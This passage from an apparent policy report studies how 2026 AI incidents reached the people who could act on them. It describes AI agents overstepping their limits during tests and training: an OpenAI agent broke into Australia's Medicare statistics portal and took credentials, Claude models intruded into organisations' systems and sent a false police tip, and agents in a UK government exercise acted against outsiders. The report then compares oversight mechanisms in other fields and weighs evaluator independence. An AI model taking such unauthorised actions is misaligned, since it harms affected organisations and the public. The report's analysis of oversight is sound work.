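| Connecticut HB 5222 (pilot) | Up to five chosen organizations assess systems | The state sets the risk standards | Depends on the terms of the pilot | Depends on the terms of the pilot |
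| EU rules for the most capable general-purpose models (in force) | Providers report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay; the voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days | No fixed action or deadline | Authorities may share information and issue warnings, but must protect trade secrets | No audit required; companies that signed the code send available outside evaluations |
| EU rules for high-risk systems (postponed to December 2027 and August 2028) | Providers report serious incidents to national authorities in 2 to 15 days | Take appropriate measures within seven days | Every serious incident to the Commission, and some to bodies that protect fundamental rights; trade secrets stay confidential | Yes, if a notified body refuses or withdraws approval |
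| US federal framework (operating) | Developers give early access, officially by choice, up to 30 days before release | No published duty | No published duty; most of the framework is secret | No published rule |
| International network of institutes (operating) | Members share what they choose | Nothing | Nothing; members publish some joint results | No |

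## How long did the AI incidents of 2026 take to reach someone who could act?

In most of the 2026 incidents with public dates, outside organisations took about three months to learn that an AI model had interfered with their systems. The models were doing tests or training tasks at the time, and the organisations had usually noticed nothing. For most of that time, the developer did not know either. In Australia, though, OpenAI knew for at least four weeks before it told the agency whose system its agent had entered.

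The table uses local dates. "Unknown" means that nobody has published a date.

| Incident | Event | Detection | Notice to the affected party | Notice to a public authority | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September (a government agency runs the portal); prime minister's office about 19 September | By 24 September |
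| OpenAI models access three other Australian agencies | June | Mid-August | 10, 18 and 24 September | The same dates, since all three are public bodies | 28 September |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems during security tests | April at the earliest | 24 July | 27 July for two; unknown for the third | Unknown | 30 July |
| A fourth intrusion by a Claude model | January | August | Unknown, but by 9 September | Unknown | 9 September |
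| Claude model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Unknown | 7 October | 7 October (the police); unknown for the White House | 9 October |
| Agents act against outsiders during a UK government test | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | Unknown, but before publication for GitHub | 28 July | 4 August |

### Four Australian agencies

The Medicare case has the best records, because the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from them. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, the agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI discovered this only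 after the Hugging Face break-in in July, when it reviewed billions of old training and evaluation runs. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August.

OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI says it had wanted to complete its investigation and then give agencies a detailed account, but accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its aim was reasonable, but the email had only five paragraphs, and the delay doesn't seem to have made it accurate. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Less than three weeks later, Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026) that the model had taken login credentials.

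The government then lost more time. OpenAI had sent its email to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, which Services Australia checked once a day. Staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The email described a "security vulnerability", and the agency handled it as one, spending the next working days checking that the weakness was real. Information Age reports that the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the incident for nine days. Services Australia did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September, although OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence in its original email.

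The finding quickly reached people who could repair the portal, but not people who could ask whether the same thing had happened elsewhere. It had happened at three other agencies. OpenAI told Victoria's health department on 10 September, the crime statistics bureau in New South Wales on 18 September and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September. The last notification was probably the least urgent, since the files the agents downloaded from the institute appear to have been public. But if OpenAI had told one national body about all four incidents in August, that body could have warned the agencies together.

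An informal route also failed. Bot Mutiny, citing The Guardian, recounts that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met Sam Altman in September and said Altman had not mentioned the breach. It is unclear whether Altman knew about it at the time.

Officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready, but the government announced it first, as Coker (2026) reported on 24 September in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. OpenAI apologised four days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions from Australian lawmakers, and the company conceded that it had botched its handling of the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). That hearing came close to accountability in Bovens's sense, but it took place nearly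 four months after the breach.

### Anthropic's security tests and a false tip

Anthropic notified people much faster once it had found incidents. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own security tests for similar cases and stopped running such tests. By Friday 24 July it had found three incidents. It contacted the three affected organisations on Monday 27 July and published an account on Thursday 30 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) adds that the two organisations it had reached had not detected the activity, and that it was still trying to reach the third.

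The earliest of these intrusions happened in April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company whose test environment it was using, realised this. Anthropic acknowledges that both companies could have found out sooner by monitoring the tests as they ran or by reading the logs more carefully.

Some members of Congress doubt that the first warning signs appeared on 23 July. They wrote to Anthropic on 10 August to ask whether anyone there or at Irregular had seen unusual activity earlier, such as unexpected network traffic. The Office of Rep. Casar repeated the question in a follow-up letter, noting that Anthropic's reply had not addressed it, but letters from members of Congress do not compel an answer. If someone had noticed something in May, part of the apparent delay in detection would be slow escalation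 inside one of the companies.

Anthropic's July search missed the fourth intrusion, which dated from January and took about seven months to find. The company had notified all affected parties by 9 September, but it has not said when it notified them.

The false tip took a similar path. On 18 July, a Claude model that was making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen webpages filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about an unsolved murder, implying that it might have information. The police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the submission in their records. The site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it.

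Anthropic has not said when it found the tip. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that the company found it more than two months after the event. If so, Anthropic told the police within about three weeks of finding it.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that the company briefed the White House on the cases involving government websites and notified each agency. Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly because they asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It considers these cases much less severe than the earlier intrusions, which is fair as a judgement about security, and the false tip in a murder case seems to have done no harm. But a police force may take such a tip more seriously than an AI company does, and it can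 do so only if the company decides the case is worth reporting.

### When the overseer caused the incident

In late July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) caused an incident with one of its own security exercises. It ran the exercise 122 times with several models, and in ten of the runs agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model.

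The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped all the runs within about an hour. They briefed the authorities that day, including the National Cyber Security Centre, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. AISI told GitHub, the software platform where much of the activity took place, before publishing its account on 4 August. It has also contacted other affected parties but has not said when. It published further analysis in October.

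This was the fastest case by far, even though AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it happened. Its general network security took three days to catch the kind of activity that the two developers found only by searching old records. AISI was also in a better position to tell the government because it is part of it.

At least one outsider noticed a problem before AISI did, or at about the same time. While an agent was still running, someone on GitHub publicly challenged the harmful code it had submitted, and the project's maintainer rejected it. Apparently neither had any way to know that the code came from a government test, so they could not have told AISI. If the agent had identified its operator when it contacted people, they would have known where to complain.

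AISI's *Incident Report* acknowledges that the institute made mistakes by allowing the agents onto the internet, not telling them what was off limits there, and not reconsidering the risk quickly enough as models improved. AISI planned to ask METR for an independent review, but the two had not agreed on its scope when the report was published. AISI is one of the bodies that might investigate when a developer's test goes wrong, but it largely chooses who investigates when one of its own does.

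### Where the time went

| Incident | From event to detection | From detection to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | About two months | About six weeks |
| Anthropic's three intrusions | Three months or more for the earliest | Three days for the two organisations it reached |
| Anthropic's fourth intrusion | About seven months | Unknown, but less than six weeks |
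| False tip to police | Reportedly more than two months | Less than three weeks, if so |
| AISI's test | Up to three days | The same day for authorities, up to a week for GitHub |

Late detection accounts for most of the delay in every case involving a developer. A reporting deadline would have had a limited effect, because such deadlines usually start when the company discovers the incident. If a 72-hour limit like New York's had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 15 August, 26 days sooner than it did but still 57 days after the break-in. A strict deadline could also discourage a company from searching its old records thoroughly. It would work better alongside a duty to monitor agents while they run.

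OpenAI took weeks to tell the agencies after detection. The company says it was waiting to finish its investigation, which makes the delay harder to classify as slow escalation. No AI law seems to have required it to tell them sooner, and the Australian government is only now preparing dedicated AI safety legislation, for 2027. This is the clearest case of a delay that a duty to notify would have shortened. Anthropic notified people within days without such a duty, although it had three organisations to contact, while OpenAI had billions of runs to search.

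General data-breach laws don't fill the gap very well, because they typically make the organisation that holds the data responsible for notifying people. In one of Anthropic's cases, a model reached several hundred rows of a company's live data. If that company was one of the two that had noticed nothing, it could not have reported the breach until Anthropic told it.

Published reports considerably shortened the delays. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in prompted Anthropic to start its search within two days, and the break-in also led OpenAI to discover the Australian incidents. If OpenAI had kept quiet in July, the organisations that Claude models had entered in April might have gone much longer without knowing. A regulator that received incident reports could deliberately produce the same effect by telling other developers what to look for, without naming the victim.

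### Responses on the public record

These few cases can be compared with a much larger collection. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next*, took 9,705 entries from three databases of AI incidents and used a language model to extract what people did in response to each one. They sorted the responses into eight categories. Four came from an existing classification of ways to reduce AI risk: governance, technical security, operations, and transparency, which includes incident reporting. The researchers added four more, because companies and governments often do things that risk frameworks leave out:

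- restricting or withdrawing a system
- legal and regulatory action
- financial remedies and market restrictions
- avoidance and denial.

The added subcategories made up 37% to 42% of the labels, depending on the database. The model found no response for about 29% of the entries. Each entry relied on a single news article, usually the first one linked to the incident, so the model may have missed responses, such as action a company took later.

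In their taxonomy, Popchanovska and colleagues treat denial as harmful in itself because it blocks or delays information that regulators, courts and the public need. None of the three organisations behind the 2026 incidents denied them. OpenAI apologised, set up a taskforce to propose better rules for reporting such cases, and offered credits for cyber defence, a response that would fall mostly under reporting, investigation and remedies. Anthropic's failure to answer the question from Congress is closer to avoidance, though it could have been an oversight. The Medicare case suggests that a company can delay information for weeks without denying anything. The taxonomy has no category for lateness, so a notice sent after three days and one sent after three months would both count as incident reporting.

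Like the handful of cases here, the databases include only incidents that became public. In all six rows of the first table, the organisation responsible for the agent worked out what had happened and told the others. No victim traced an intrusion back to an AI company on its own. If a developer doesn't search its records, or doesn't disclose what it finds, its incidents are missing from the sample and its record looks better than that of a company that disclosed its incidents. The missing cases also make the delays look shorter than they are, because an intrusion from January that nobody has found yet has already gone unreported for longer than any in the table.

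## How do other fields oblige someone to answer a finding?

In the AI incidents of 2026, outsiders usually learned what had happened because the organisation running the agents decided to tell them. Finance, aviation and the coroners' courts rely less on voluntary disclosure. Some of their rules require whoever finds a problem to report it, and others require whoever receives a finding to reply within a fixed time.

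### Auditors who must go over the client's head

A company chooses and pays its own financial auditor, which makes the auditor reluctant to report it to the authorities. In 1995 the US Congress added Section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act to deal with clients who ignore their auditor's warnings. As the U.S. Code sets it out, the procedure has five steps:

1. An auditor who notices signs of an illegal act works out whether one probably happened and how it could affect the accounts.
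2. The auditor tells management as soon as practicable and makes sure the board's audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential.
3. The auditor reports its conclusions to the full board if the act is material to the accounts, nobody has taken timely and appropriate action, and it expects to have to resign or depart from its standard report as a result.
4. The board has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, and must give the auditor a copy of the notice.
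5. If the copy doesn't arrive, the auditor has one more business day to send the SEC its own report. It must do this even if it resigns.

A company can keep the matter from the regulator by fixing it, but if the company does nothing, the SEC should hear about it within two business days of the report to the board. Private parties cannot sue the auditor over what it says in that report, and the SEC can fine an auditor that wilfully fails to send one.

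Auditors have rarely used the last steps. GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), a review by the audit office of Congress, counted 29 reports from 1996 to mid-May 2003. The SEC had taken action against eight of the companies, was still investigating ten and had closed the other 11 cases without formal action, sometimes because the company had corrected the problem after talking to officials. By comparison, the SEC handled about 600 enforcement cases in a single year, roughly 140 of them involving accounting or auditing. It still receives fewer than ten Section 10A reports a year, according to the SEC's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request; Reinstatement without Change* (2025).

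John Dingell, the congressman who had asked for the review, called the numbers "abysmal" in a letter published by the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats. But the numbers could be low because the threat works. In GAO's earlier *Review of Reporting Under Section 10A*, the accountants' professional institute argued that boards usually deal with illegal acts once an auditor raises them. SEC officials agreed this was one reason for low numbers, but thought auditors might also be deciding they did not need to report.

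There is some evidence for the SEC's suspicion. By May 2003 it had brought seven cases against auditors for failing to report, and five of them had accepted suspensions of one to ten years. Section 10A also has no effect on frauds that auditors never notice, and auditors fail to expose most frauds. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* examined reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, and found that auditors had revealed 14% of them and employees 19%.

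Illinois could copy this procedure for its yearly AI audits, since it is unclear whether those auditors must report bad results to the state. Charnock and colleagues quote the Illinois law as requiring an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section". An auditor who found a serious failure would therefore normally have found a breach of the law, which is what triggers Section 10A. If the company then didn't fix the problem, the Attorney General would hear about it. But most findings by AI evaluators don't involve a breach of any law, so they would need a different trigger.

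Section 10A will cover Anthropic's financial auditor once the company is publicly listed, but it is unlikely to reveal much about AI safety. The illegal act must have a material effect on the company's accounts, and California's maximum penalty of $1 million for failing to report an incident would hardly affect them.

### Bank auditors after BCCI

British law goes further for banks. In July 1991, regulators closed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), which operated in dozens of countries, because of widespread fraud. At the time, a British bank's auditor could warn the Bank of England about a client without breaching confidentiality, but did not have to. Lord Justice Bingham, who led the official inquiry, recommended turning this right into a duty. Britain did so in 1994, and a European directive, widely known as the post-BCCI directive, followed in 1995.

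The British duty now comes from the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 and regulations made under it. An auditor must tell the regulator if the auditor reasonably believes that a firm may have broken the rules in a way that matters to the regulator, or may be unable to stay in business. The auditor doesn't have to wait for the board to fail to act, as an American auditor does under Section 10A. The European rules require the auditor to report "promptly" but don't set a fixed number of days.

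Auditors and supervisors did not stay in close contact despite the duty. After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, a House of Lords committee criticised both sides for meeting so rarely as the crisis approached, calling this a "dereliction of duty". Penalties have also been rare. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct in Britain, fined an audit firm for the first time in August 2024, when PwC paid £15 million. PwC had suspected that its client London Capital & Finance might be involved in fraud, but had not told the regulator. The client later collapsed, owing money to more than 11,000 investors.

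Evaluators who work inside AI companies are in a similar position to bank auditors in 1991. METR may publish much of what it sees at Anthropic, but no AI law clearly requires it to warn a regulator about a danger the company is ignoring.

### Accident investigators who are owed a reply

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents and recommends ways to prevent more of them. It cannot make anyone adopt its recommendations, but under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), must reply to each one in writing within 90 days. The reply must state whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, with a timetable for any action and detailed reasons for any refusal. The NTSB publishes the recommendation and the reply in a free database. The department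 must also send Congress a yearly report on unfinished and refused recommendations about airlines, and explain any deadlines it has missed. For urgent recommendations, the department's own policy shortens the reply deadline to 30 days (DOT (2026)).

The NTSB then grades the reply. Under the NTSB's *Status Explanation*, an open recommendation has an "acceptable response" if the recipient plans to do what the board asked, and an "acceptable alternate response" if a different plan would achieve the same goal. The response is "unacceptable" if the recipient disagrees without convincing the board, or is moving too slowly. The board tracks each recommendation until it closes it with a final grade. Because the people who made the recommendation judge whether the reply meets it, this system would have helped in Australia's obesity debate, where the government kept the wording of the recommendations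 but changed their meaning.

Recipients eventually adopt most of the board's recommendations. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) reports an acceptance rate between 80% and 83% for every year from 1988 to 2008. More recent figures for aviation are lower. *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations* (Roggow, 2025) followed all 187 aviation recommendations that the board issued from 2015 to 2019. By the end of January 2025, the board had closed 80 as acceptable, 29 as unacceptable and nine for other reasons. The other 69 were still open, at least five years after the board made them. Recipients had therefore satisfied the board on 73% of the recommendations with a final grade of acceptable or unacceptable, but on only 43% of all 187.

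The median time to close a recommendation was 1,463 days, or four years, excluding the 69 still open. But the FAA took only three days to act in one urgent case, when the NTSB asked it to ban open-door passenger flights with harnesses that people could not quickly release. In 2016, the board asked the FAA to require flight data recorders on charter flights and similar services, and has repeated the request five times since. In *Up in the Air*, Featherston, Sterman and colleagues count at least 19 deaths in later accidents that led the board to repeat its concerns, including the 2020 helicopter crash that killed the basketball player Kobe Bryant.

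Cost is one reason for the delays. A former head of the FAA told Featherston and colleagues that his agency had to show that a new rule's benefits justified its costs, whereas the NTSB could recommend whatever it saw fit. The researchers found cost-benefit analysis mentioned in at least 29 of the cases in which the NTSB had graded the FAA's response unacceptable. Outsiders can at least see this disagreement because the correspondence is public.

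Congress does not owe the NTSB a reply. In January 2025 a military helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people, and a year later the board made 50 recommendations. By July 2026 the FAA and the Army had agreed to close a helicopter route and to stop relying on pilots to keep aircraft apart by sight. The House and Senate had each passed a bill but not agreed on a final version, according to WTOP's *NTSB chair urges Congress to implement safety recommendations* (2026).

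The NTSB also sends recommendations to aircraft manufacturers and airlines, but this law doesn't require them to reply either. An AI developer is more like Boeing than like the FAA, so copying the American law would require a regulator, but not the company that built the model, to answer an AI investigator. Meta's promise to answer its Oversight Board within 60 days does apply to the company itself, but it is voluntary.

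### Confidential reports to a neutral party

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

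The FAA set up a national safety reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. The next year NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can now send reports to its Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts remove the names, return a dated receipt and add many reports to a public database. If a report describes a hazard that needs attention, they send an alert to whoever can fix it.

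Reporters get protection in return. A federal regulation bars the FAA from using the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents and crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it will still waive a fine or licence suspension for someone who sent NASA a report within ten days. The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent, did not involve an accident, a crime or a lack of competence, and was the person's first in five years.

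People send the system roughly 100,000 reports a year, compared with the handful that auditors send under Section 10A. The number of dangerous events may be different, because reporting is voluntary and several people may report the same event. Raji and colleagues warn that voluntary reports can also be biased. For example, residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to complain to their city about poor streets. Still, complaints can help inspectors decide where to look. In one study that Raji and colleagues cite, complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes did at later inspections.

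The system is much better at getting findings reported than at getting them answered. NASA asks the recipients of its alerts what they did in response, but they don't have to reply.

A similar reporting system for AI could accept reports of near misses, such as an agent briefly getting out of its test environment. AI engineers don't have licences to lose, so the system would have to offer them something else, such as protection from dismissal or from lawsuits over confidentiality agreements. Lawmakers could also reduce the fine for a company that promptly reported an honest mistake, but they would first have to introduce such a fine.

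### Coroners' reports to prevent future deaths

Coroners in England and Wales investigate violent, unnatural and unexplained deaths. If a coroner learns of something that could cause more deaths, the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 requires the coroner to report it to a person or organisation that may be able to act. The recipient has 56 days to reply, though the coroner can extend this. The reply must describe what the recipient has done or will do, with a timetable, or explain why it won't do anything.

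The duty to respond to a coroner's report covers private companies as well as public bodies. In October 2022 a London coroner sent a report to Meta, Pinterest, Snapchat and Twitter after an inquest found that online content had contributed to the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell. A coroner could also send such a report to an AI developer.

The weakness is that nobody can punish a recipient for failing to reply. *Preventable Deaths Involving Medicines* (Harrison France and colleagues, 2023) looked for replies to coroners' reports on deaths involving medicines between 2013 and 2022. Of the 1,245 expected replies, 630 (51%) were not on the judiciary's website. The true response rate was probably higher, because some replies may not have been published, but some of the published replies may have been late. In 2025 the Chief Coroner began publishing the names of organisations that had not replied.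 Naming them is cheap and easy to copy, but works best on organisations that care about their reputation.

Coroners also have no power to check whether a recipient has kept its promises. They can't grade replies as the NTSB does, so a vague reply that arrives on time satisfies the law.

### Reviews that the regulator orders

The FCA can order a review of a firm without waiting for a finding. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act, it can require the firm to commission a report from a "skilled person", often an accounting or consulting firm, or appoint one itself. The firm pays in either case. The FCA sets the questions and the deadline and receives the report. Its rules require the firm's contract with the reviewer to let the reviewer speak directly to the FCA. The firm's staff and suppliers must help the reviewer.

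The BCCI case shows how useful this power can be. In March 1991 the Bank of England used an earlier version of it to order a report from Price Waterhouse, BCCI's auditor. The Bank received the report in June, with evidence of massive fraud, and closed BCCI less than two weeks later.

The FCA orders dozens of these reviews a year. It normally keeps the reports confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often firms correct the problems. In one well-known case, the FCA ordered a review of how Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses. In September 2016, the reviewers reported widespread mistreatment. The bank set up a complaints process and refunded some fees, but in 2018 the FCA concluded that it could not discipline the managers because most business lending was outside its remit. The public saw the full report only because a parliamentary committee published it.

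The EU's AI Office has a similar power to appoint outside experts, but California's Office of Emergency Services does not.

### Audit offices that come back

GAO, which counted the Section 10A reports, audits the federal government and usually can't enforce its advice. But a federal agency that receives a GAO recommendation has 180 days to tell GAO and several congressional committees what it has done in response. GAO lists the recommendation publicly and checks on progress until the agency has carried it out or GAO decides it no longer applies. In most recent years, agencies have carried out roughly three-quarters of GAO's recommendations within four years.

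GAO does the counting itself, and a sensible auditor avoids recommending what an agency could never do, so the figure may partly reflect modest recommendations. Congress also controls the agencies' budgets. An AI evaluator could easily keep a similar list but would have no comparable committee to send it to.

| Mechanism | Who must act | Deadline | If they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 10A | The board tells the SEC | 1 business day | The auditor must tell the SEC within another business day |
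| British bank auditors' duty | The auditor tells the regulator | None in days | The regulator can fine the auditor |
| NTSB recommendations | The Secretary of Transportation replies | 90 days, or 30 if urgent | The gap is public, and the NTSB can grade the response unacceptable |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Nobody has to report or reply | 10 days, to qualify for protection | The reporter loses the protection |
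| Coroners' reports | The recipient replies | 56 days | The Chief Coroner publishes its name |
| Skilled-person reviews | The firm pays and cooperates | Set for each review | The FCA can discipline the firm |
| GAO recommendations | The agency reports to GAO and Congress | 180 days | Congress can press the agency |

### What AI oversight could borrow

Raji and colleagues compared 13 audit systems in areas such as children's products, organic food and nursing homes. Auditors in all 13 had some access to confidential information, which AI evaluators often lack. Twelve systems let auditors recommend changes, but only four required public disclosure of the results. The comparison did not record whether anyone had to answer the auditor, although that can matter as much as disclosure. The Belfer Center study also compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and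 finance, and modelled its call for formal response and follow-up on those bodies.

The duty to reply is probably the easiest mechanism to borrow, because it doesn't require a regulator to decide who is right. Grading the replies, as the NTSB does, would make it harder to get away with an evasive one. Someone also has to check later whether the organization has done what it said it would. Raji and colleagues note that repeated audits showed Facebook still discriminating in job and housing advertisements after it had said it would stop.

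The board that inspects American audit firms does not publish certain defects if the firm fixes them within 12 months. AI evaluators could apply the same rule with a much shorter deadline. This would give companies a reason to fix faults quickly, and the public would learn about any that remained. The evaluators would need a right to publish that the company could not take away, and they would still have to withhold details that could help an attacker.

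### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Financial auditors check accounts against detailed standards that the profession has built up over decades. AI evaluators still disagree about how to test for many dangers, and Kalkar and colleagues note that the criteria for independent verification are neither complete nor consistent across states. Even detailed standards don't guarantee agreement. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, though training and peer review helped. But without settled standards, it is hard to justify an automatic penalty for a bad result. A duty to reply depends less on such standards, because a company that thinks a test was flawed can say so.

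AI models also change much faster than aircraft. An airliner may fly for 30 years, so a recommendation that takes four years to carry out can still save lives. A developer may have replaced a model several times in that time. Even the coroners' 56-day deadline and Meta's 60-day deadline may be too long. A useful reply would have to identify the version in which the developer fixed the fault and confirm that the next model does not have it.

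Many of these mechanisms also rely on a regulator that can stop someone from doing business. The SEC can suspend auditors, the FCA can restrict financial firms, and the FAA can ground aircraft. Charnock and colleagues note that on-site evaluations are common in nuclear power and banking, where companies need official permission to operate. The EU's AI Office can restrict a model's access to the market, but American states don't license frontier developers. Without that power, oversight bodies may often get no published answer even when a reply is required, as happens to coroners.

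Aviation also has a legal definition of an accident, based on death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft, and operators must notify the NTSB immediately when one happens. A coroner likewise has a clear starting point, a death. It is much harder to say when an AI incident has occurred, and California's definition leaves out many near misses. Confidential reporting suits AI better in this respect, because an engineer can report something worrying without first working out whether it meets a legal definition.

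## How closely should oversight bodies be tied together?

Reporting duties and reply deadlines tie oversight bodies more closely together, which helps findings pass from one body to the next. But bodies that grow too close may stop catching one another's mistakes. Deliberative theorists count both decoupling and overly tight coupling as faults, but don't say how much connection is right. In AI oversight, a lot depends on what passes between the bodies. Passing on a finding rarely makes the next body less independent, but money, job offers and control over publication easily can.

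### The case for closeness and the case for distance

Close ties save time. The UK AI Security Institute briefed the national cybersecurity authorities on its July incident the same day, whereas OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal went unread in a public inbox. They also let evaluators see more. Anthropic wants its embedded evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does. A standing link also makes someone responsible for each finding. An American auditor whose client ignores a warning about an illegal act knows whom to tell next and by when, but an AI evaluator usually has to work that out alone.

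Keeping oversight bodies separate protects their judgement, because people who work beside the designers of a safeguard will find it harder to call it worthless. Separate bodies also have separate chances to catch an error, and a company that wins over one still has to win over the others.

Evaluators also have practical reasons to keep secrets from developers, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. If a developer records an evaluator's test questions, those questions may end up in the training data for its next model, which could then score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. An evaluator who uses the developer's interface reveals the questions by asking them. This is why OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on a semi-private version of the reasoning test ARC-AGI, and not on the version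 that the test's creators keep fully private.

Developers have secrets too, such as a model's weights and how they trained it. Bucknall and colleagues call it a "mutual privacy problem" when each side needs something the other wants to keep private. One part of the problem is easy to solve. Evaluators need to know that the model they tested is the one on sale, so a developer could give each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing else about it.

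### When agreement is weak evidence

Suppose three evaluators each miss a dangerous behaviour 30% of the time. If they miss it for unrelated reasons, all three will miss it only about 3% of the time (0.3³), so three clean reports are quite reassuring. If they all run the same flawed test, they will miss it together 30% of the time, and the second and third reports add nothing. Even if only half of each evaluator's misses have a shared cause, all three will miss the behaviour about 15% of the time, and adding more evaluators with the same blind spot will barely help. A regulator that reads only the three reports can't tell which of these cases applies.

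Oversight bodies can make the same errors for several reasons. They may use the same data, such as a developer's own logs. Staff who move from a developer to an evaluator bring expertise, but also the developer's assumptions about what is worth testing. Bodies with the same funder may avoid the same subjects.

Oversight bodies can also share assumptions. Ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the EU, are building common approaches to testing AI, according to the network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). Common methods make results comparable across borders, but a flaw in one method could mislead all ten members.

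Credit rating agencies made this kind of mistake before the 2008 financial crisis. As Kalkar and colleagues recount, banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, so the investors who relied on those ratings all misjudged the risk at the same time.

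AI evaluation already depends heavily on a few organisations. METR has a team at Anthropic, advises the EU's AI Office under a contract, and works with the UK AI Security Institute. It is also one of four assessors that signed agreements with OpenAI in November, though OpenAI's terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Each arrangement is sensible because few organisations can do this work, but if METR overlooked some kind of risk, two developers, a regulator and a government institute might overlook it too.

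The British institute also helps fund METR, and it planned to ask METR for an independent review of the institute's own July incident. METR might well be frank, but a reviewer that the institute doesn't fund would be more convincing.

### Are evaluators and developers one professional circle?

The AI Evaluator Forum, which organised the open letter on embedded evaluators, has twelve member organisations. Joe Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that many of them are closely tied to one another, to the AI industry and to charities linked to effective altruism. For example, a METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce, and the chief executive of Guidelight, another evaluation group, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. The Center for Democracy and Technology, also a forum member, makes a milder criticism. Kalkar and colleagues quote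 its warning that evaluators and company staff often share social networks and ideas about AI risk, which could create a "monoculture".

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No". The article quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it had to meet the legal standard of independence for accountants. Anthropic could also take back any authority METR has over it.

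These ties have become a political issue in Washington. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the leading developers. Besides the links to effective altruism, critics have pointed out that an Anthropic employee recently moved to METR, and that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's foundation.

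The evaluators and their defenders have several answers. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials say that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at leading developers are well suited to testing models. Evaluators also publish rules about money, which vary a good deal:

- METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, but it does use a significant amount of free access to their models.
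- Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. All of this was unrestricted donations, and no funder may have editorial control.
- Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay for their work, under a clear conflict-of-interest policy.

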